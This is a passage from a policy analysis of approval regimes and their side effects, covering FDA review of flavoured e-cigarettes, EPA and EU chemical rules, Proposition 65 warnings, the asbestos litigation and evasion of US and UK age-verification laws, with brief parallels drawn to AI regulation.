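
Suppose a tobacco-flavoured product gets 1,000 smokers to switch and attracts 100 teenagers, while a strawberry one attracts 1,000 teenagers. If the benefit per switcher (g) equals the harm per teenager (h), the strawberry product must get more than 1,900 smokers to switch. With 1,200 it would still do more good than harm on its own, but the FDA would refuse it because the 200 extra switchers would not make up for the 900 extra teenagers.

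The agency calls this the comparative-efficacy standard, as Wilson (2026) explains for a federal appeals court in *VDX Distro v. United States Food & Drug Administration*. A company can try to meet it with a trial that randomly assigns smokers to one flavour or the other, or with a study that follows smokers over time.

### Six million applications

The FDA extended the 2009 law to e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands were already on sale. It let them stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, with a final deadline of 9 September 2020. Companies applied for more than six million products. By May 2026 the agency had authorised 45, according to *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

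That is about one product in 133,000, but the ratio exaggerates how hard the test is, because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. A single company, JD Nova, had listed about 4.5 million of them, and the FDA refused to file its application. The denials of flavoured products are better evidence of the difficulty. *FDA's Vape Ban Hits the Right Note* (Hull, Clissold and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency rejected about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. The average applicant therefore had about 3,750 products and could not have run a trial on each.

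Most of the 45 authorised products taste of tobacco. The FDA authorised four menthol products from NJOY in 2024 and two from Juul in 2025, after both companies showed that menthol helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. On 5 May 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it had authorised four products from Glas, two menthol, one mango and one blueberry.

These were the first fruit flavours authorized, and Glas had not met the usual test. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that many smokers switched in the company's three-month study, but that the data showed no statistically significant difference between the fruit flavours and tobacco. FDA officials excused Glas from showing an added benefit because users must unlock each device, which makes youth use unlikely. If the lock works, y_f is about equal to y_t in the inequality above, the right-hand side falls to about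 zero, and the decision is less inconsistent than it looks. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network objected the day after the decision, in *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026).

### Whether the denials were a ban

On 26 August 2021 the FDA announced that it had denied applications for 55,000 flavoured e-cigarette products, and it went on to deny 946,000 in just over two weeks. It said in the announcement that a maker of a flavoured product would need a randomised trial, a study following users over time, or equally reliable evidence. Two small makers of bottled liquids, Triton and Vapetasia, asked for time to run such studies. The FDA denied their applications about three weeks later, and the companies sued.

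The e-cigarette makers won in the Fifth Circuit in January 2024 by ten votes to six, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In the majority opinion in *Wages and White Lion Investments v. Food & Drug Administration*, Oldham (2024) traced what the FDA had told companies over several years. In 2018 an official presentation stated that applicants needed no specific studies. In 2019 the agency wrote that it did not expect applicants to need long-term studies, and it described their plans for keeping products away from children as "critical". The makers then submitted detailed marketing plans, which the FDA did not read "for the sake of efficiency".

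On this basis the majority compared the process to a wild goose chase. The FDA had never said it was considering a ban on all flavours, but by January 2024 it had approved none of more than a million flavoured products. The majority did not count menthol as a flavour. According to the National Law Review's summary, the majority accused the FDA of imposing a de facto flavour ban while avoiding the required public consultation. The 2009 law lets the FDA ban a flavour openly, but the agency must first publish a proposal and invite comments.

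### What the Supreme Court decided

In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that judgment. Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* summarises Justice Samuel Alito's reasoning that an agency may change its position if it admits the change, gives reasons and considers people who relied on the old one. The Court held that the FDA's denials were consistent enough with its earlier guidance on scientific studies, comparisons with tobacco flavour and the types of device it would pursue. That guidance had been vague and had made no firm commitments.

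The FDA did not contest that it had changed its position on marketing plans, so the Court sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to consider whether reading the plans would have made any difference. The Court also declined to decide whether the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting its standard, so it never ruled on whether the denials amounted to an unlawful ban.

Two panels of the Fifth Circuit have since described the same standard in opposite ways. In June 2026 Wilson, writing for one panel, called it "a balancing test, not a ban", because a company with good enough evidence could pass, and a few had. He added that the public-health test itself prohibits nothing, since the prohibition is on selling without authorisation. In August 2026 the other panel held in the NicQuid case that the standard was a de facto ban, and that the FDA had to consult the public before adopting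 it. Judge Jerry Smith sat on both panels and wrote the second opinion.

The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because they apply different statutes. In June the court considered only whether the standard was a "tobacco product standard" under the 2009 law, such as a limit on pesticide residue. In August it applied the general law on how agencies make rules. It relied on internal memos that, in its view, left FDA staff no real freedom to approve a flavoured product without a comparative study. The court did not hold that the standard was wrong, and the FDA may adopt it again after a consultation. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the standard in the same month, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026).

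The standard seems to be a de facto ban for small makers of bottled liquids, but a difficult, passable test for well-funded makers of sealed devices. NJOY, Juul and Glas all sell devices with sealed pods and could pay for studies. Triton sells bottles of liquid that people pour into other companies' devices. The FDA has told applicants that the only safeguards it has found sufficient against use by teenagers are locks on the device, such as a fingerprint reader. A bottle cannot have one, so its maker is left with the comparative trial. If a trial cost $2 million and a bottled flavour earned $50,000 a year, the maker would need 40 years to recover the money.

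The FDA has a reasonable case on the merits. As many as 2.55 million young Americans used e-cigarettes in 2022, and about 27 per cent of them used menthol ones. Most young users got e-cigarettes from friends or relatives, or stole them, so age checks in shops could only partly limit their access. But this does not explain why the FDA waited until after the deadline to tell applicants clearly what evidence it wanted.

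### The unauthorised market and the 2026 reversal

Most of the refused products, and many that nobody ever submitted, went on sale anyway. The analytics firm IRI counted more than 9,000 e-cigarette devices on sale in the United States in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2020. The FDA had authorised 23 products at the time. Altria, the tobacco company that owns NJOY, estimated in 2025 that illicit flavoured disposables made up more than 60 per cent of the market. Altria loses sales to these products and wants the government to act against them, but nobody seriously disputes that they make up a very large share of the market.

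The FDA asks whether a flavoured product does better than an authorised tobacco-flavoured one. The size of the illicit market weakens this comparison, because many buyers would otherwise choose an unauthorised mango disposable. For them, a legal mango product adds little risk and may be safer, because the FDA has examined it. However, the number of young users fell to about 1.6 million in 2024 even though illicit products were widely available, so the denials did not lead to the surge that some critics predicted.

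In May 2026 the FDA changed course and posted guidelines that could allow more unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto the market, shortly before its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned. The Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected the decision. Paediatricians, parents and health groups sued, arguing that the policy lets products be sold without the legally required review (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). The maker of the flavoured liquid Naked 100 has asked to join the case to defend the policy, since a reversal could force its products off the market (Law360, *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

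The guidelines changed how the FDA enforces the law without changing the law. They lower p, the chance of a penalty, in V − C − pL, but the products remain unapproved. A later commissioner could raise p again, so a cautious company might still hesitate to build a factory.

In September 2026 the FDA also announced that it would rethink the approval process. *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, which favours the change, describes a lawsuit that two Altria subsidiaries filed that month. The companies complain that the FDA has not decided each application within 180 days, as the 2009 law requires. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, R.J. Reynolds' subsidiaries have asked to join the suit, and the companies say that reviews delay their products by years while illegal Chinese ones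 flood the market.

### Edited embryos and the closed desk

The budget clause that stands in the way of the startup Origin Genomics dates from December 2015. It bars the FDA from acknowledging an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo and treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day period in the rule for drug trials never begins.

Congress needed the second part because a trial can begin at this stage unless the FDA objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing such trials, the agency could not have objected, and the trials might have gone ahead.

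Besides the editing of genes for disease or appearance, the American clause blocks a treatment meant to prevent some inherited diseases. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with a little DNA of their own, and can pass severe diseases on to their children. Doctors can move the parents' genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The clause applies because a child born this way can pass on the donor's mitochondria. Britain legalised the treatment in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births.

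Congress must renew the clause every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Supporters of the clause can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to edit embryos safely and that a mistake could pass to later generations.

### What a workable approval rule includes

In all three cases, the company must prove its point before it may act. The cases differ mainly in what the company can find out and what it can do if the answer is no.

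| | Medicines | Flavoured e-cigarettes | Edited embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the evidence beforehand | Meetings with the FDA, and written agreement on trial designs | Vague guidance, with clear demands only after the deadline | None |
| Deadline | 180 days in law; in practice, targets of 6 or 10 months after filing, mostly met | 180 days in law, often missed by years | The clock never starts |
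| Reasons for refusal | A letter listing the faults | A letter, often much the same for every applicant | None |
| Chance to repair the application | Yes | Not in the mass denials | None |
| Appeal | Hearing, then the courts | The courts | No decision to appeal |
| Results | About nine in ten applications succeed | Ten flavoured products by May 2026, counting menthol | No trials |

E-cigarette makers were therefore given reasons for a refusal and could appeal, as drug companies can. But they lacked the other protections drug companies have, which are an early and clear statement of the evidence required, a deadline that the FDA keeps, and time to fix a faulty application. The courts could not make up for these gaps. Triton and Vapetasia spent more than three years in litigation and still had no authorisation after the Supreme Court ruled.

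Meeting review deadlines also costs money. Before 1992, the FDA took more than two years on average to review a new drug. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review targets, and the agency hired more reviewers and became much faster. When millions of e-cigarette applications arrived in 2020, fees from makers of cigarettes, cigars and similar products funded the FDA's tobacco work, and e-cigarette makers paid none. Legislators who want to require approval on the drug model, as some people propose for AI, would have to fund the reviewers as well as set the deadline.

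These protections do not lower the standard. If Congress dropped the embryo clause, Origin Genomics would still need to convince the FDA that its first trial was reasonably safe, and it might well fail. But the agency would have 30 days to object and would have to explain any objection to the company.

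## Find out what silence and warnings lead to (chemicals)

In 2016 Congress changed the law so that a new industrial chemical has to wait if the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives no answer. It had made the same change for medicines in 1962. The EPA has published figures from before and after the 2016 change.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers chemicals in products such as plastics, paints and lubricants, but not medicines, food or pesticides. A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. It must submit the safety data it already has, but need not run any tests first.

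Until June 2016, the company could start production after the 90 days unless EPA had acted. EPA could extend the period to 180 days, but to stop a chemical it needed grounds for concern, and it often lacked the data to establish them. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency dropped about 80 per cent of notices from further review and let the chemicals go to market.

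Since then, EPA has had to make a finding on every notice. If it finds that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it finds that the chemical may be risky, or that there is too little information to tell, EPA must issue an order restricting or blocking the chemical. If EPA misses the deadline, it must normally refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

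| | Before June 2016 | June 2016 to 1 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If EPA says nothing | Production may start | Production may not start |
| Notices counted | 40,151 received since 1979 | 2,357 completed |
| Allowed under an order with restrictions | 1,729 consent orders (4%) | 1,055 (45%) |
| Withdrawn by the company | 2,082 "in face of action" (5%) | 489 (21%) |
| Blocked, at least until tested | Not counted separately | 23 (1%) |
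| Cleared without restrictions | The great majority | 790 (34%) |
| New chemicals entering production each year | 267 to 431 (fiscal 2010–15) | 85 to 124 (fiscal 2021–25) |

The total for the earlier period comes from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The two columns are not fully comparable, because the older withdrawals include only those made when EPA was about to act. But that difference is very unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in the share of chemicals under restrictions.

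The 2016 change made chemicals wait for EPA's answer by default, but it left the strictness of the reviews to whoever was running the agency. Under the same statute, EPA cleared 267 of 402 notices without restrictions in fiscal 2019 and 20 of 145 in fiscal 2023. The administrations in charge in those years differed on what "unlikely to present an unreasonable risk" required.

### What waiting does to a product

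EPA has finished fewer than one in ten reviews within the 90-day deadline, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025) by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The backlog began at once, because the new requirement restarted 337 reviews already under way. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that 453 chemicals were under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year.

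The council, which represents chemical manufacturers, doesn't mention that EPA was waiting for the company in 144 of the 446 notices pending in November 2025, either for more information or for a signature on an order. This weakens its complaint, but about 300 cases were still with the agency. EPA completed 148 reviews in fiscal 2025 and received 175 new notices. At that pace, clearing the queue would take three years even if nobody filed anything more.

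A delay can act as a ban without any refusal, because it reduces V in V − C − pL. Suppose a new coating would be worth $1 million to its maker if sales began now, and that testing and paperwork cost $300,000 up front. Launched on time, it brings in $700,000 more than it costs. Now suppose the maker must wait three years, values money a year away at 10 per cent less, and each year runs a 30 per cent risk that its customer will settle on another product. The expected value falls to

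$1,000,000 × (1/1.1)³ × 0.7³ ≈ $258,000

which no longer covers the $300,000. A company that foresaw the wait would not file. Under the old default it would have known that the wait could not exceed 180 days unless EPA found a reason to intervene.

Companies are filing fewer premanufacture notices. EPA received 589 in fiscal 2015 and 152 in fiscal 2025. The American Chemistry Council blames the amended law and uncertainty about review times, and dates the steepest fall to fiscal 2017. EPA's count shows the sharpest drop in fiscal 2019, from 371 to 178, when the standard filing fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000. The higher fee probably deterred speculative filings, since only about a third of the notices filed before 2016 led to production. But the number of chemicals entering production has also fallen by more than half, so the decline was not limited to speculative filings.

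Borst (2025) reported in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that EPA has blamed the delays on a shortage of staff and money, while GAO faulted the lack of a standard review process. Both could be right, since EPA had to make findings on about five times as many notices as before. In GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*, some manufacturers said that delays had damaged their relations with customers and kept them out of markets. Meanwhile, the chemicals they hoped to displace stayed on sale, and many of those were among the roughly 62,000 that were already in use when the Act took effect and never went through the review.

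EPA also faces pressure over the chemicals it approves. In August 2026 two non-governmental organisations asked the Ninth Circuit to review its approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Early in 2026 Congress held hearings on changing the law, then put the matter off. In September it extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

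### No data, no market: the EU's REACH system

The European Union, by contrast, bars the sale of a substance if safety data are missing, but lets a company that has filed the data go ahead if the regulator doesn't reply. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more tests at higher tonnages. The rule covers old substances as well as new ones. The company may go ahead three weeks after filing unless the agency objects, and at that stage the agency checks only that the file is complete.

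Companies had registered 21,551 substances by May 2018, the last deadline for existing ones. They had pre-registered about 143,000 ten years earlier, but the difference is a poor measure of how many substances REACH removed from the market, because pre-registration was free and companies listed anything they might conceivably sell. Some substances surely disappeared because they earned too little to pay for the tests, even if they were safe.

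REACH also has a disclosure duty. At the end of 2025, the agency's list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body, had about 250 entries. A supplier whose product contains more than 0.1 per cent by weight of a listed substance must tell its business customers, and must reply within 45 days to any consumer who asks. Few consumers are likely to ask. Hartmann and Klaschka (2018), in *Do consumers care about substances of very high concern in articles?*, surveyed 1,321 people who already took an interest in harmful substances, and only one in seven felt well informed about this right. Among those who did not deal with chemicals at work, three-quarters had never heard of it.

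The harshest step is authorisation, which applies to 59 of the listed substances. Each has a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without permission from the European Commission. A use can therefore become illegal without any official refusing an application. For two of the four plastic softeners with a sunset date in February 2015, no company applied, so the uses that needed permission became illegal.

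Silence has the opposite effect for companies that apply in time, because they may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. Chromium trioxide, used in chrome plating, had a sunset date in September 2017. The Commission did not rule on the main application until December 2020, so platers who relied on it worked lawfully for more than three years without an answer. The EU's Court of Justice then annulled much of that permission in 2023, and officials began preparing a direct restriction to replace authorisation. This suggests that a sunset date works well where users have alternatives but badly where thousands of firms have none.

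In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, and it planned a proposal for 2022. In September 2025 its internal scrutiny board gave the draft a negative opinion, and the year ended without a proposal.

### How a warning removes a product

Under California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, a business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before knowingly exposing people to any of the about 900 chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The law does not ban the sale of any product. Once the state lists a chemical, businesses have 12 months to comply. No warning is needed if the exposure is low enough, but the business has to prove that it is.

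Private enforcers bring most cases. Anyone may send a business and the authorities a notice of violation, and if no public prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days, the sender may sue. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation per day. The sender keeps a quarter of it and can recover legal fees. A Californian enforcer need not have bought the product, whereas Illinois gives people a fixed sum for their own faceprints. CalChamber's *Proposition 65*, from the state's main business lobby, calls the result a "cottage industry" of bounty hunters.

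Proposition 65 suits usually settle, and the settlements go further than the statute because private plaintiffs and defendants' lawyers in effect write product standards. SGS, a testing company, lists several settlements in *California Proposition 65 Reformulation of Chemicals in Consumer Products* (2025). For example, makers of snorkel masks and clear shelf dividers agreed to reformulate or warn if a wipe test finds more than 3 micrograms of bisphenol A (BPA).

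Whether a company reformulates or prints the label comes down to another small sum. Let M be its yearly profit on the product, d the share of that profit the label would cost it, and R the yearly cost of doing without the chemical. It reformulates if

dM > R

A purse maker that makes a profit of $500,000 a year and could switch to lead-free pigment for $20,000 will switch if a warning label would reduce its profit by more than 4 per cent. If a big retailer refuses to stock labelled purses, the maker may lose nearly all its profit, even if no shopper ever reads the label.

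The evidence fits that account. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues at Silent Spring Institute interviewed 32 large manufacturers and retailers for a study published in 2025, and 78 per cent said they had reformulated products because of the law, according to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*. The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* reports that 63 per cent of manufacturers said the law had also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. The sample is small, and the companies that agreed to talk may have been prouder of their record than the rest.

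Measuring products helps show what warnings lead to. The Center for Environmental Health (CEH), a campaign group that brings Proposition 65 suits, found that the share of faux-leather purses with lead pigments fell from 34 to 8 per cent over seven years (CEH's *NGO study*). The drop is large and CEH's lawyers had targeted these purses, but the group has an obvious interest in the result. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* summarises an earlier study that found falling exposure to listed chemicals in California and nationwide. This decline is harder to credit to the law, because if manufacturers changed their products everywhere, no unaffected state is left for comparison.

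A warning duty steers companies away from listed chemicals, but not necessarily towards safe ones. The Hill reports that companies that switched usually checked only that the replacement was not also listed. Many makers of till receipts replaced BPA with its close relative BPS. California later listed BPS as well, and the share of BPS among chemicals named in enforcement notices rose from about 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 34 per cent in the third, according to the National Law Review.

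### When the warning is ignored or unlawful

If a company cannot remove the chemical, R is effectively infinite, so the company prints the label. If its competitors can't remove it either, all their products carry the same label, shoppers have no unlabelled alternative, and d falls towards zero. Californians see Proposition 65 warnings in car parks, hotels and cafés, and most keep using these places. The threat of a lawsuit also encourages unnecessary labels, because adding one costs almost nothing while leaving out a required one can cost a great deal. Since 2018, companies have been able to use a short version of the warning that doesn't name a chemical. From January 2028 it must name at least one, which should make it a little harder to print on everything.

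Acrylamide has been the hardest case because it forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy food, and nobody can take it all out. Proposition 65 still led Frito-Lay and other makers to agree, in a 2008 settlement with the state, to reduce acrylamide in their crisps. A Los Angeles judge ruled in 2018 that coffee sellers had to warn about it too, but the state exempted coffee the following year.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the acrylamide warning on food was unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to make statements, except about facts that are not in serious dispute. California had listed acrylamide because of animal studies, and studies of people's diets had not clearly shown that it causes cancer in humans. In 2025 a federal judge barred both the attorney general and private enforcers from requiring the warning. The state appealed that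 June, and the court set mediation for February 2026. The law firm Steptoe, which takes the businesses' side, objects in *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update* that the state still credits Prop 65 with getting businesses to reduce acrylamide.

A warning may push manufacturers to make a safer product and still mislead customers about how sure scientists are. A legal cap on acrylamide in crisps would not have required anyone to make a disputed statement, so the First Amendment would not have been an obstacle.

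### The asbestos ban that failed

EPA tried an open ban once, on asbestos. It began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a rule banning almost all products containing asbestos in three stages. The Fifth Circuit threw the rule out in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith wrote that opinion, and 35 years later he wrote the opinion calling the FDA's flavour standard a de facto ban.

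At the time, TSCA required EPA to control a dangerous chemical with "the least burdensome requirements" that were adequate. The court took this to mean that EPA had to consider its options in order of burden, with labels near the start and a total ban last. To justify a ban, EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of each option and show that none of the less burdensome ones was enough. It had compared only two scenarios, no further regulation and no asbestos.

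The court also objected to the cost. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved. Yet EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 148 to 202 lives, or only about $2 million to $5 million per life. Most of the benefit came from banning asbestos brakes. The judges were nearly persuaded on that part, but EPA had not studied whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would crash more often with other kinds. EPA should have answered that question, but the demand for a full analysis of every option less restrictive than a ban was much harder to satisfy, for asbestos or any other substance.

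EPA argued that it could safely ban products that had no substitute yet, because a company could apply for a waiver if none appeared. The court rejected this argument because a waiver put the burden on the applicant and EPA planned to grant waivers only in "very limited circumstances". The judges saw that a product could be effectively banned even if waivers were available in theory, and they refused to let EPA use the waivers to avoid justifying the ban.

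Only a ban on new uses of asbestos survived the ruling. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter and that EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. Nakayama (1992) welcomed the decision as a case study in how courts can prevent wasteful regulation. His argument about the pipe is reasonable, but it is hard to see the next 25 years as a sensible balance of costs and benefits for every chemical in use.

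Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Those uses included brake parts, gaskets, and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The Trump administration considered reopening the rule but dropped the idea in July 2025, according to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*.

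Industry groups, a steelworkers' union and health campaigners challenged the rule, some arguing that it went too far and others that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because no petitioner had properly shown that the rule harmed it or its members. The industry associations had written about a sentence on this point, and Olin, a company the rule regulated directly, had dropped out in May. The ban stands, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful.

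A ruling two months earlier suggests that the associations might have won. In September the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, which had prohibited 40 of its 53 uses (Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges found that EPA's risk assessment was arbitrary and lacked sufficient evidence, and they sent it back to the agency too (Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*). Proposition 65 had already prompted some makers of paint stripper to remove the solvent, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence*, an article on how public bodies assess hazards.

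### Why procedure is easier than a ban

To ban a chemical already in use, EPA has to assemble the evidence, publish a rule and defend it in court against companies with money at stake. When EPA reviews a new chemical, the company has to satisfy the agency, and a gap in the evidence counts against the company.

Procedural barriers also leave less for a court to overturn. From 2016 to late 2025, EPA blocked 23 new chemicals by formal order, and the Fifth Circuit cancelled nine of those orders in 2024. Over the same period, companies withdrew 489 notices. They must have withdrawn some for ordinary business reasons, but a company has no decision to appeal after it withdraws a notice or while the notice is pending. It can ask a court to make EPA decide, but the court can't order EPA to decide in the company's favour.

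When the law requires a warning, officials do even less. California lists a chemical, private lawyers look for products that contain it, and manufacturers remove it to avoid the warning label. Nobody in government has to show that a purse with lead pigment does more harm than good, or what replacing the pigment would cost.

The drawback is that the easy route applies to any new chemical, whether or not it is known to be harmful. Under the 2024 rule, chlorine plants have until at least 2029 to replace their asbestos diaphragms. But a company with a new chemical for the same plants could not sell it for general use until EPA had made its finding, even if there was no known evidence of harm.

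## Look for evasion and chilling effects

After 2016, American companies sent EPA far fewer notices of new chemicals, but that count doesn't reveal what companies did instead of filing. Some people covered by a procedural requirement evade it by continuing the activity without complying. Others give up something lawful because they fear breaking the rule, which is a chilling effect. Both lower the regulator's figures, so either can be mistaken for success.

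### Four forms of evasion

One form of evasion is moving abroad. PimEyes, a website that finds other pictures of a person from a photograph of their face, withdrew from Illinois because of the biometric law but kept the faces of Illinois residents among the nearly 3 billion images in its database. A lawyer, Brandon Wise, sued on behalf of five residents, according to WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*. His firm tried to deliver the legal papers to the chief executive in Tbilisi, then to an address in Dubai, then to what appeared to be the company's headquarters in Belize, but found nobody. He dropped the case after nearly two years. In V − C − pL, the Illinois damages made L enormous, but p was close to zero. Clearview, an American company that the ACLU could find, had to settle. A rule on frontier AI would be similarly hard to enforce if foreign developers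 released open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Relabelling means changing the product or its description just enough to fall outside the rule. In 2020 the FDA told Puff Bar, a popular brand of flavoured disposable e-cigarettes, to stop selling without approval. The brand returned in 2021 with nicotine that it said was made in a laboratory. The 2009 law covered only products made or derived from tobacco, so Puff Bar claimed it didn't need approval. Congress closed the gap in March 2022 by extending the law to nicotine from any source.

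Sometimes a firm obeys a rule and its customers switch to a firm that doesn't, as many vapers did when they bought unauthorised e-cigarettes. The best measurements of this switching come from studies of American age-verification laws.

Compliance on paper only is harder to spot, because the firm takes every step the rule requires. Britain's largest dating apps had age checks in place by late 2025 to keep out under-18s. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that 12 per cent of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three biggest apps in May 2025, before the legal duty began, and that the share was the same in December. Those who visited in December spent between one and four hours on an app that month, so some were probably getting past the check. But the December sample had only 118 teenagers, so the true share could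 have been anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. The apps have since started to tighten their checks, for example by testing whether the camera is pointed at a live face or a photograph.

### Age-verification laws in the United States

Since 1 January 2023, Louisiana has required any website on which more than a third of the material is pornographic to check that visitors are adults, using government identification or a commercial service. Twenty-five states now have similar laws, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the one in Texas, as Lawfare reports. The laws allow adults to watch pornography, but Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors in almost every one of these states. XVideos, its main rival, which operates from the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open, although Florida has since sued it.

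Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used this split to measure evasion in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* They collected Google's figures on how often people in each state searched for "pornhub", "xvideos", "vpn" and "porn" between January 2022 and October 2024. A VPN (virtual private network) routes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so a Texan can appear to be in California. Google scores each term from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest week.

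A plain before-and-after comparison would mix the law's effect with everything else that changed. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control for the states with laws. This is a prediction of what searches would have been without the law, based on states that had none and on how searches had moved together beforehand. If Y is the actual score in state i and week t, and Ŷ is the predicted one, the effect is

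Y_it − Ŷ_it

averaged over the states and the twelve weeks after each law began. The team registered its method in advance, which left it less room to pick a flattering one.

| Search term | Average change in score | Change against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "pornhub" | −33.8 | −51% |
| "xvideos" | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| "vpn" | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +3.5 | +4.3% |

They then reran the analysis with other start dates, methods and time windows, producing 800 estimates for each term. The direction held in at least 98 per cent of the estimates for every term but "vpn", where it held in 81 per cent. The estimates where it did not hold all used the day a law passed as the start date, instead of the day it took effect. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same main figures.

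The two large percentages do not cancel out, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. If Pornhub had 300 and XVideos 100, the laws would leave them with about 147 and 148, and the total would fall by about a quarter.

In Louisiana, by contrast, Pornhub stayed open because the state's system can confirm that visitors are over 18 without revealing their identity. Searches for Pornhub fell by about as much as elsewhere, but searches for VPNs rose by only 3 to 5 points, and the rise soon faded. A tolerable way to comply seems to have made people less inclined to disguise their location but no more willing to prove their age. This evidence comes from only one state, so the conclusion is tentative.

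### What search data cannot show

Search data miss people who type a site's address or use a bookmark. Google locates users by their internet connection, so a Texan who evades the law with a VPN drops out of the Texas figures, as if they had stopped visiting the sites. The data also don't distinguish adults from children, although the laws exist to protect children.

Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, ran a similar analysis for a think tank and is critical of the laws. Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47 per cent in the week of a block, and the increase faded over about twenty weeks, while searches for "free porn" stayed about 25 per cent higher. People who have installed a VPN have no reason to search for one again, so the decline in VPN searches doesn't show that evasion fell.

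Browsing records avoid much of this. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied a panel of about 550,000 American internet users from 2022 to 2024. Software on the panel members' phones and computers logged each visit, whether or not a VPN was running, and the researchers knew where each person lived. They compared people in states where sites had just restricted access with people in states where they had not. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites before the restrictions:

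- about 50 were at sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued at restricted sites through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law
- 10 stopped

The total fell by about a tenth, much less than the quarter you would expect from the search figures. The two studies measure different things, but VPNs probably explain much of the gap, since they preserved 30 of the 50 hours that would otherwise have been lost. Brown and colleagues also found no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25, a shift that critics of the laws had feared.

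Their data also have gaps. The panel includes only adults, and 87 per cent of the devices were desktop computers, though people mostly watch pornography on phones. The software could not record browsing in private windows. The researchers treat 18- to 24-year-olds as the closest proxy for teenagers.

### Britain since July 2025

Britain's age-check rule for pornography sites applies nationwide, and Ofcom can fine sites that break it. Since 25 July 2025, sites have had to use checks that Ofcom considers highly effective. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular sites had these checks, including all of the top ten, and another ten blocked British visitors. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third.

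Some of that fall is evasion. Jain reports in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* that, according to Ofcom, daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to 1.5 million in mid-August, then settled at around 900,000 in November. Ofcom's traffic estimates miss anyone whose VPN was already on when a session began. The law also took effect nationwide on the same day, so there is no unaffected region for comparison.

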